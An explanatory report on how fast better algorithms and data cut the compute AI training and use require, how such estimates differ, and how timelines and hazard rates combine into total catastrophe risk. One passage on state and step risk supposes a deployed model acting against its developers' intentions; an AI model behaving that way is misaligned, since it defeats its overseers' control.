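# Algorithmic progress, AI timelines and accumulated risk

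## What do algorithmic progress, timelines and accumulated risk mean?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in training methods that reduces the computation a given ability requires. It matters to forecasters because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, and so may bring advanced AI earlier than hardware growth alone would suggest. The arrival date matters to people who study catastrophic risk because it affects both what can go wrong beforehand and how much safety work researchers can finish by then.

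A shorter wait for advanced AI leaves fewer years in which a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster can strike first, but it also leaves fewer years to learn how to make the AI safe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, described this trade-off and remarked that researchers had put much more work into predicting the date than into asking which date would be best. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. A more skilful surgeon may turn up later, but the disease can kill the patient during the wait.

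McAleese counts existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Bostrom counts the life-years of people now alive, so deaths from age and illness weigh heavily in his assessment. Because they measure different outcomes, they could agree on every probability and still prefer different AI timelines.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation for modern language models, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²²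 FLOP. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a great deal in ability.

Comparing methods requires holding ability fixed and measuring the effort needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) argued for this approach because gains in test scores are hard to interpret. For example, a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is far more impressive than one from 89 to 94 percent, though both are gains of five points. The paper used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the fixed level and counted the operations that later networks needed to match it. The fall in that count over the years is algorithmic progress, and its rate is usually stated as a factor per year.

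Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency gained since a stated base year. Suppose a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same ability. A developer who adopts it without changing their training compute is in the same position as one who keeps the old method and triples the compute. With the new method, 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute becomes 3 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP. If the developer also doubles the physical compute, effective compute is six times what it was, because gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, as Hernandez and Brown observed. The base year is part of the unit, as it is for money adjusted for inflation.

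Some researchers report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives an example in which each year's innovations halve the compute needed for some level of performance, so effective compute doubles every 12 months. A halving time of d months is a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, so eight months is about 2.8 times a year and sixteen months is about 1.7.

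The same idea works for a single technique. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its performance with and without the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute needed to reach the better performance without the technique. The gain is C′ divided by C. More generally, it is the factor by which an older method's compute must be multiplied to match a newer method's performance. The gain is relative to a family of models, and the data often support only a lower bound, for instance when a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it.

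A single multiplier also assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, draws ability as a line that rises with training compute, and a better method as a shift of the whole line to the left. The assumption holds if the new line is parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the training run, and a figure for algorithmic progress means little without the amount of compute at which it holds. The essay adds that "algorithmic" may be the wrong word, since better training data may account for much of the saving. This report keeps the common term and uses it to cover data too.

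The distinction between catch-up progress and frontier progress causes the most confusion. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what earlier models did. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures it by fitting a line through the models that reached each level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. Frontier progress consists of gains that let the best models do something new. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet exercise measured catch-up progress, and they thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

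The two can differ sharply. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. This is a large gain for developers catching up to an existing model, but it does much less for those trying to build a model more capable than any existing teacher, and the arrival of advanced AI depends on this second group.

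### Timelines and milestones

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when a milestone will be reached, including some chance that it never will be. People often quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival. But two forecasters with the same median can disagree about how likely arrival is in the next three years, and that early part of the distribution may matter most for safety planning. The time left until arrival, called the window, T, is uncertain because the arrival date is uncertain.

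A timeline also needs a named milestone, and the common ones differ a good deal:

- An automated coder is an AI that fully automates software engineering; Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes it from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in McAleese's wording, AI as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks.
- High-level machine intelligence, as a 2014 survey of experts defined it, can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".
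- Superintelligence is AI "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that McAleese adopts.

These are working definitions, and surveys and forecasting sites word them differently. Changing a few words can move a forecast date by years, so two dates are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone under the same definition.

Treating a timeline as a single date leads to errors even in careful work. In the 2014 survey, the median answers were a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. McAleese adds the 30 years to 2040 and lists superintelligence in a table as 75 percent likely by 2070. This is right only if high-level machine intelligence arrives in exactly 2040. By the survey's median answer, there was a 50 percent chance it would arrive later, and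 the 30 years would then start later too.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. Forecasters use it to track how close current models are to automating long projects. The takeoff period is the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. It has its own name because AI that can write all the software for AI research may speed up the research that produces its successors, so progress may not continue at its usual pace.

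### From a yearly risk to a total

McAleese defines total risk as the cumulative probability that a catastrophe occurs over time. Total risk is not simply the sum of the yearly probabilities.

The starting point is the hazard rate, λ: the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. With a constant rate it is λ times the length of the period, and with a changing rate it is the area under the curve of λ. The probability of at least one catastrophe in the period is then

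P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's example, the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, so H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of survival. If the chance of surviving each month is 0.99, the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. Dividing the year into days or hours instead of months brings this figure closer to e^(−0.12), about 0.887. The probability of catastrophe is slightly below 12 percent because later months add risk only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

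The correction is negligible at low hazard and grows as the hazard rises. A cumulative hazard H of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Doubling H to 2.77 raises the probability to about 94 percent, and no finite hazard takes it to 100. It is therefore easier to add the hazards from separate sources and convert the total to a probability at the end. A one-off event with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe adds −ln(1 − 0.2), or about 0.22, to that total.

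In this calculation, safety work lowers the hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures safety knowledge on a logarithmic scale, so that each addition of log 2 to the stock halves every later hazard. One such halving before the start of Gan's year would cut the monthly rate to 0.5 percent and the year's probability to just under 6 percent. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, as Gan points out, so the amount needed for a halving is unknown. λ hasn't been measured either, because there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. The formula therefore turns judgments about rates into judgments about totals without making them any better founded.

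### State risk and step risk

Some dangers grow with the length of the wait, while others do not. Nick Bostrom popularized this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), although the Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces an earlier use to Nick Beckstead in 2013.

State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. The standard example is an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year of exposure.

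Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes from making an advance, however long the advance takes. The usual example is the first launch of a superintelligent system. McAleese describes a spike of risk during or just after the launch, after which either the catastrophe has happened or the danger from that step has passed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares this to crossing a minefield, where running does not help because the runner crosses the same ground as the walker. Preparing before the crossing can help. The step risk of reaching advanced AI can therefore depend on when it arrives, and arrival risk, p(T), is that risk when arrival comes at time T.

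Gan identifies both state risk and step risk within AI, which is more convincing than treating natural disasters as state risk and AI as step risk, though the EA Forum entry does call AI perhaps the clearest example of a step. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use, which is state risk. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is step risk, which depends on how much capability increases rather than how fast. If a developer takes twenty months over an advance that could have taken ten, the months of exposure to each model double while the step risk stays the same, unless researchers use the extra months to make the models safer.

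An early arrival also reduces total state risk only if that risk ends when superintelligence arrives. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence which shares human aims would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks, including background hazards such as nuclear war. If nuclear war remained just as likely afterwards, an earlier arrival would only move some of the dangerous years from before it to after it.

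A better training method affects the total probability of catastrophe by changing when AI milestones arrive. Cheaper training brings a milestone forward only if the savings reach the frontier as well as the followers, and if they keep coming when the supply of compute stops growing. A smaller T removes years of background hazard from the sum but may increase p(T). Whether the total rises or falls therefore depends on how high the hazard rate is during the window, whether arrival ends that hazard, and how much safer each additional year of preparation would have made the step.

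## How fast do better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability?

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress fall between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A developer can match last year's result with a third of the compute at the low end of that range, and with less than 2 percent at the high end. Much of the gap comes from researchers measuring different things, such as efficiency in training a model or in running it, but each estimate is also very uncertain.

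### Adding time to a scaling law

Retraining old and new designs side by side is expensive at modern scale, so most researchers work from models that developers have already trained. They start with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, the usual starting point for this subject, uses

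L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. Raising N or D shrinks the last two terms, with diminishing returns.

Ho and colleagues added time to this equation by assuming that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens t years after the base year performs like a base-year model with N × e^(g₁t) parameters and D × e^(g₂t) tokens, where g₁ and g₂ are yearly growth rates. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g₁ + g₂, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g₁ + g₂) years.

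The researchers fitted these rates to test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The models' training compute spanned eight orders of magnitude. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year (between 1.8 and 6.3), which people usually round to 3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the choice of equation matters a good deal, especially at the fast end.

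Growth in compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did. At the paper's estimated rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. The researchers also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, larger models and more data explain about 81 percent of the improvement. The largest algorithmic advance was the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use. It improved performance as much as using about 7 times the compute would (between 3 and 46), equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress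 at the average rate.

There are three reasons to be careful with the 8-month figure. No pair of models in the dataset shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. New methods and bigger training runs tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date, which the paper's lead author has since called clearly false in an essay for Epoch AI.

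The figure also covers only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages in which developers teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. The fit averages over published models ranging from small academic ones to the largest of their day, so the figure doesn't separate frontier progress from catch-up progress.

### Measuring the frontier with stitched benchmarks

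Benchmarks test the abilities people care about, such as writing software, more directly than text prediction does. But the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

Each model has an ability score and each benchmark has a difficulty. A model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, and is 50 percent when they are equal. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took some of the tests each of them took. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

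To get from ability to algorithmic progress, the paper relates a model's ability score S to its training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

Here k measures how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set new records for ability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

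Unlike a catch-up estimate, an estimate of frontier progress depends on the fitted line. Nobody trained a model with GPT-5's abilities using the methods of 2023, so the compute it would have taken has to be estimated from the line. The answer is therefore very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations imply 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute improved ability less in the Llama 3.1 models, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's improvement to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three generations, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Twelve models from one company are limited evidence for an industry-wide rate.

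The paper also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they set records for ability. The rate among these models was higher, about 9 times a year (between 3 and 40). One likely reason is that a developer with an enormous budget can set a record using fairly ordinary methods.

Algorithms account for more of the progress in these results than in the 2024 paper. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates from the Rosetta Stone figures that software accounts for about 52 percent of the growth in ability at the frontier, and compute for the rest. This share is not directly comparable with the 2024 paper's, which concerns text prediction up to 2023, because the Rosetta Stone figures come from benchmarks on which newer kinds of training improve scores.

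### How quickly others catch up

MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year covers only catch-up progress, in models released from 2023 to 2025. MIRI measured ability with the Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It took training compute from Epoch AI's database and fitted a separate trend line for each level of ability. The slope of each line gives a yearly rate.

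These rates range from 2 times a year at one level to about 30,000 times a year at another, with a median of 16. Their weighted average on a logarithmic scale, using weights the author chose by judgement, is 57, rounded to 60 in the title. The 30,000-fold rate is based on six models released within seven months. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25.

That line starts with Grok 3, a model xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week after its release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by the available estimates. Methods had not improved tenfold in that week. One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. On this view, removing the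 two models would lower the estimate to roughly what earlier research had found.

Rerunning the MIRI analysis without the two models lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. Several ability levels that neither model had influenced also showed rates of 16 to 26 times a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that removing two models had still changed the average a lot.

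The critic's other objections are stronger. A method that produces rates of both 2 and 30,000 cannot support a precise figure. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data, so some of the apparent saving may not carry over to other work. MIRI allowed for much of this by giving its overall estimate of 20 times a year an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The two sides' forecasts for the following year were fairly close, with a central figure of about 13 times from the critic and 20 from the author. An appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper had used nearly the same method and found a median of about 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 400, though Ho and colleagues considered this method less reliable than their main approach.

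It makes sense that catching up is faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know the result is possible, can often find out roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

### The cost of running a model

A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to use. MIRI checked its trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so running it on the whole index costs about $38 by the author's rough prices, about eleven times the $3.40 for the older one.

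Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, directly measured the cost of using models. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price, then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a mock mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software engineering was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it rested on so few models that the interval included no fall.

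Better algorithms don't explain all of this, because prices also fall when chips improve and when competition reduces profit margins. To remove most of the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so many companies sell access to the same model and have little room for a markup. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a factor of about 3.2 a year for science and 3.3 for mathematics, with intervals of roughly 1.4 to 8.

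The choice of models matters here too. The adjusted price of a given science score did not fall at all when every open-weight model was included, rather than only those that offered a better score or a lower price. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of science scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the bottom band.

The cost of reaching a given score falls each year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because record scores take larger models and longer reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the science benchmark fixed, scores improved only about half as fast. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on mathematics and software engineering.

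The price of using a model can fall even if training has not become cheaper. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model roughly tenfold. Distillation works in a similar way.

The agreement between several well-known figures is therefore a little misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: an 8-month halving time for training; a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4 times a year (a 6-month halving time); and 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* (7½ months). But the first is for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and the third is for the cost of running models since 2024. Because these are different quantities, their similar rates don't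 confirm each other.

Tadepalli combines both kinds of evidence because the paper estimates how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. It gives half the weight to the decline in running costs and a sixth to each of three training estimates, and arrives at about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The lowest training estimate, about 1.1 times a year, comes from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and counts only savings that do not depend on the scale of training. The pooled figure depends partly on these weights, and it leaves out the Rosetta Stone and MIRI rates.

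### Reasoning training and better data

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems in many written steps before answering. It did far better on mathematics and science than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, though it probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, converts this improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. It uses a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

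The gain on the science questions was about 9 times. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Some of the difference may be because answers in mathematics are easy to check, which makes it easier to train a model on them.

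To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. Training and thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain is roughly a threefold gain from training multiplied by a threefold gain from thinking. This split is approximate because the newer model writes two to three times as much as the older one even without extended thinking, and because the comparison assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

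This was a single jump and not a yearly rate, and the main estimates treat it very differently:

- The 2024 paper leaves it out, since its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.
- The Rosetta Stone paper includes it through benchmark scores. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the jump raises the measured rate of algorithmic progress.
- MIRI scores each reasoning model at its highest level of effort and does not count the compute spent on thinking. The whole gain therefore appears as cheaper training.
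- *The Price of Progress* charges each model for every token it writes, so reasoning counts as progress only where the better answers are worth the extra text.

The effect of better training data is harder to isolate. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether models needed less data because algorithms used it better or because the data had improved, so their rate includes both. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models because the compute of the final training run leaves out the compute used for the teacher model. MIRI includes them because followers can use existing models to train new ones. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, so whether to include distilled models depends on which group the estimate is about.

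### Comparing the estimates

The difference matters when someone uses a rate in a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year, and still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study. With algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, effective compute at the frontier would grow about 15 times a year, and with 6 times, about 30. MIRI's figure of 60 does not belong in this calculation, where it would give 300 times a year, because it describes how fast followers reduce the compute needed for old abilities.

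Much of the gap between 3 and 60 exists because the figures measure different things, but a large uncertainty remains. The best direct estimate for the frontier is a 6-fold reduction a year, with a range that includes both 1 and 50. Its lead author has since guessed 10-fold, counting post-training. Forecasters have good reason to expect the compute needed for a given frontier ability to fall several-fold each year, but little basis for choosing between 3, 6 and 10.

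| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Training or use | Frontier or catch-up | Yearly factor (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard text | Training (pre-training only) | A mixture: average over published models | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, record-setting models | Score on stitched benchmarks | Training | Frontier | 6 (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, models with the best methods | Score on stitched benchmarks | Training | A mixture: best methods at any level of ability | 9 (3–40) |
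| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index | Training | Catch-up | 16–60; overall view 20 (2–200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, with cost measured by price | Use | Catch-up | 5–10 in price; about 3 from algorithms (1.4–8) |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | Benchmark score | Both: training gain includes longer thinking | Frontier | 10, once only (1–100) |
| Tadepalli | Loss or benchmark score, depending on the source | Half use, half training | Mostly catch-up | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) |

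## Would algorithms keep improving at that rate without more compute?

Most of these estimates cover years in which developers increased the training compute of their largest models four- or fivefold each year. That growth affects the estimates if some methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, because the measured savings from those methods then rise even if nobody invents anything new.

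Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* of how scaling alone can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the design it replaced in training runs of 2018's size, and 10N times as efficient in runs of 2025's size. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. The efficiency gain over the old design still grows tenfold by 2025. That looks like 1.4-fold algorithmic progress a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the switch.

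If algorithmic gains depended entirely on scale, models of equal size from different years would perform equally well, and a large enough dataset could show this. But the 8-month halving time comes from data in which newer models were usually bigger, and from an equation that assumes equal savings at every scale. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges in an appendix that its main method makes the same assumption, and it leaves savings that vary with scale to future work.

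### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold reduction in compute that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The team started with ablations. In each one, they replaced a single component of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older or simpler version, then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

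Most components made little difference. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step from after each layer to before it. This step keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, saved 1.67-fold. A newer way of representing word order saved 1.44-fold, and the choice of learning-rate schedule saved less than 5 percent.

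The savings from separate components also didn't multiply. When the team reverted four components together, multiplying their separate effects gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The team attributes these gaps to components working best with others of their own generation. An old component may perform worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, so testing it there can overstate the gain from its modern replacement.

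This is a problem for any estimate that adds up published improvements, because papers usually report gains against a baseline that favors them. Most of the 22,000-fold saving also remained unexplained. The team added figures from other studies for three things it had not tested: a 2-fold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, up to 3-fold from better data, and about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to 76-fold, which is still too small by a factor of 290.

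### Gains that grow with the training run

The ablations used very small training runs, so the team next trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results from each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the loss above 1.9. The estimated exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer benefits more from each increase in compute.

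To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The saving therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at the loss used in the ablations and 29-fold at a lower loss. A Transformer without the innovations made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so those innovations save roughly the same share of compute at any size.

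The team found one other gain that grows with scale, and it comes from dividing compute better between model size and training data rather than from network design. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, that meant about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, which developers call Chinchilla scaling after the model in that study. The two approaches perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond them.

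Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for a large training run in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, a further 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6-fold from everything else. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the savings multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and on that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain.

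A developer with little compute would have benefited far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could have been as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of what chips can do, would give over ten years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends four to five orders of magnitude beyond the runs that support it, so small errors in the exponents change the total a great deal. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if both curves still agreed with the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total has already changed by a factor of two between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning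 conference, still gives the earlier figure of 6,930. The share from scale-dependent changes has moved only from "close to 90" to 88 percent.

The gap between the exponents may also partly reflect the years researchers have spent learning how to scale Transformers. They have spent much less time on LSTMs, so an LSTM with better-chosen settings might scale better than this one did. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice before 2022, but for many models, outsiders don't know what recipe the developers used. The experiments also mainly cover network design, and they exclude better data, post-training and everything invented after 2023.

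The estimated scale-dependent share is probably too low, because the team counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, from 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study to 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

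Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, accepted the main point in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He wrote that almost all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading. Much of the progress they measured could have come from better data, or from using a few older inventions at larger scale, rather than from a flow of new algorithms.

He did not accept that scale dependence explains everything. He was wary of relying on one paper "heroically extrapolating" from such small runs, and pointed out that scale dependence might change with scale. The paper's rate of about 2-fold a year is also well below his own guess of 10-fold. And the best models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than using an old method at a larger scale does.

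Ho admits that his alternative has gaps too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, though the two designs are fairly similar. Better data and training on other models' outputs could explain some of that gain. But studies that tried to exclude models trained on such outputs still found very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers.

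### How much comes from data

Byrnes tried a rough division of the credit using nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, whereas Karpathy puts the original cost of GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might consist of:

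- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from optimisation, meaning engineering that gets more out of a particular set of chips
- 8-fold from better data

This is a guess by someone who says he is "not remotely an expert" on the subject and did not check the details. Only the hardware figure has a separate source, Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. If the guess is right, learning algorithms improved by only about 1.26-fold a year. The optimisation gains can't continue indefinitely, because chip utilisation can't exceed 100 percent.

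Byrnes also suspects that some estimates from inside AI companies, such as Dario Amodei's 4-fold a year, count the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity and buys more chips. Problems connecting them reduce utilisation to 40 percent until engineers restore it to 60. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but anyone who also counts the new chips in full as added compute has already included that gain.

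Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested experimentally how much progress came from data and how much from methods. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better recipes reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold and better datasets reduced it 12-fold. Using the newest of both reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains multiplied. The yearly factors were 1.24 for recipes, 1.51 for data and 1.57 for both together.

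These results support Byrnes's view that data mattered more than learning algorithms, at least in small models. Patel and Han doubt this holds at the frontier. Careful filtering may help a large model less because it can absorb nearly any text, whereas a small one has little capacity to waste on poor text. They also expect that their runs were too small to show many of the gains from newer recipes. They think much of the work on model design went into making very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Comparing small models at equal compute does not measure that benefit.

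### Progress at a fixed size

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The model has 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The data and model size stay the same, so any improvement has to come from methods. Gundlach puts the gain at roughly 30-fold since 2019, or about 1.6-fold a year.

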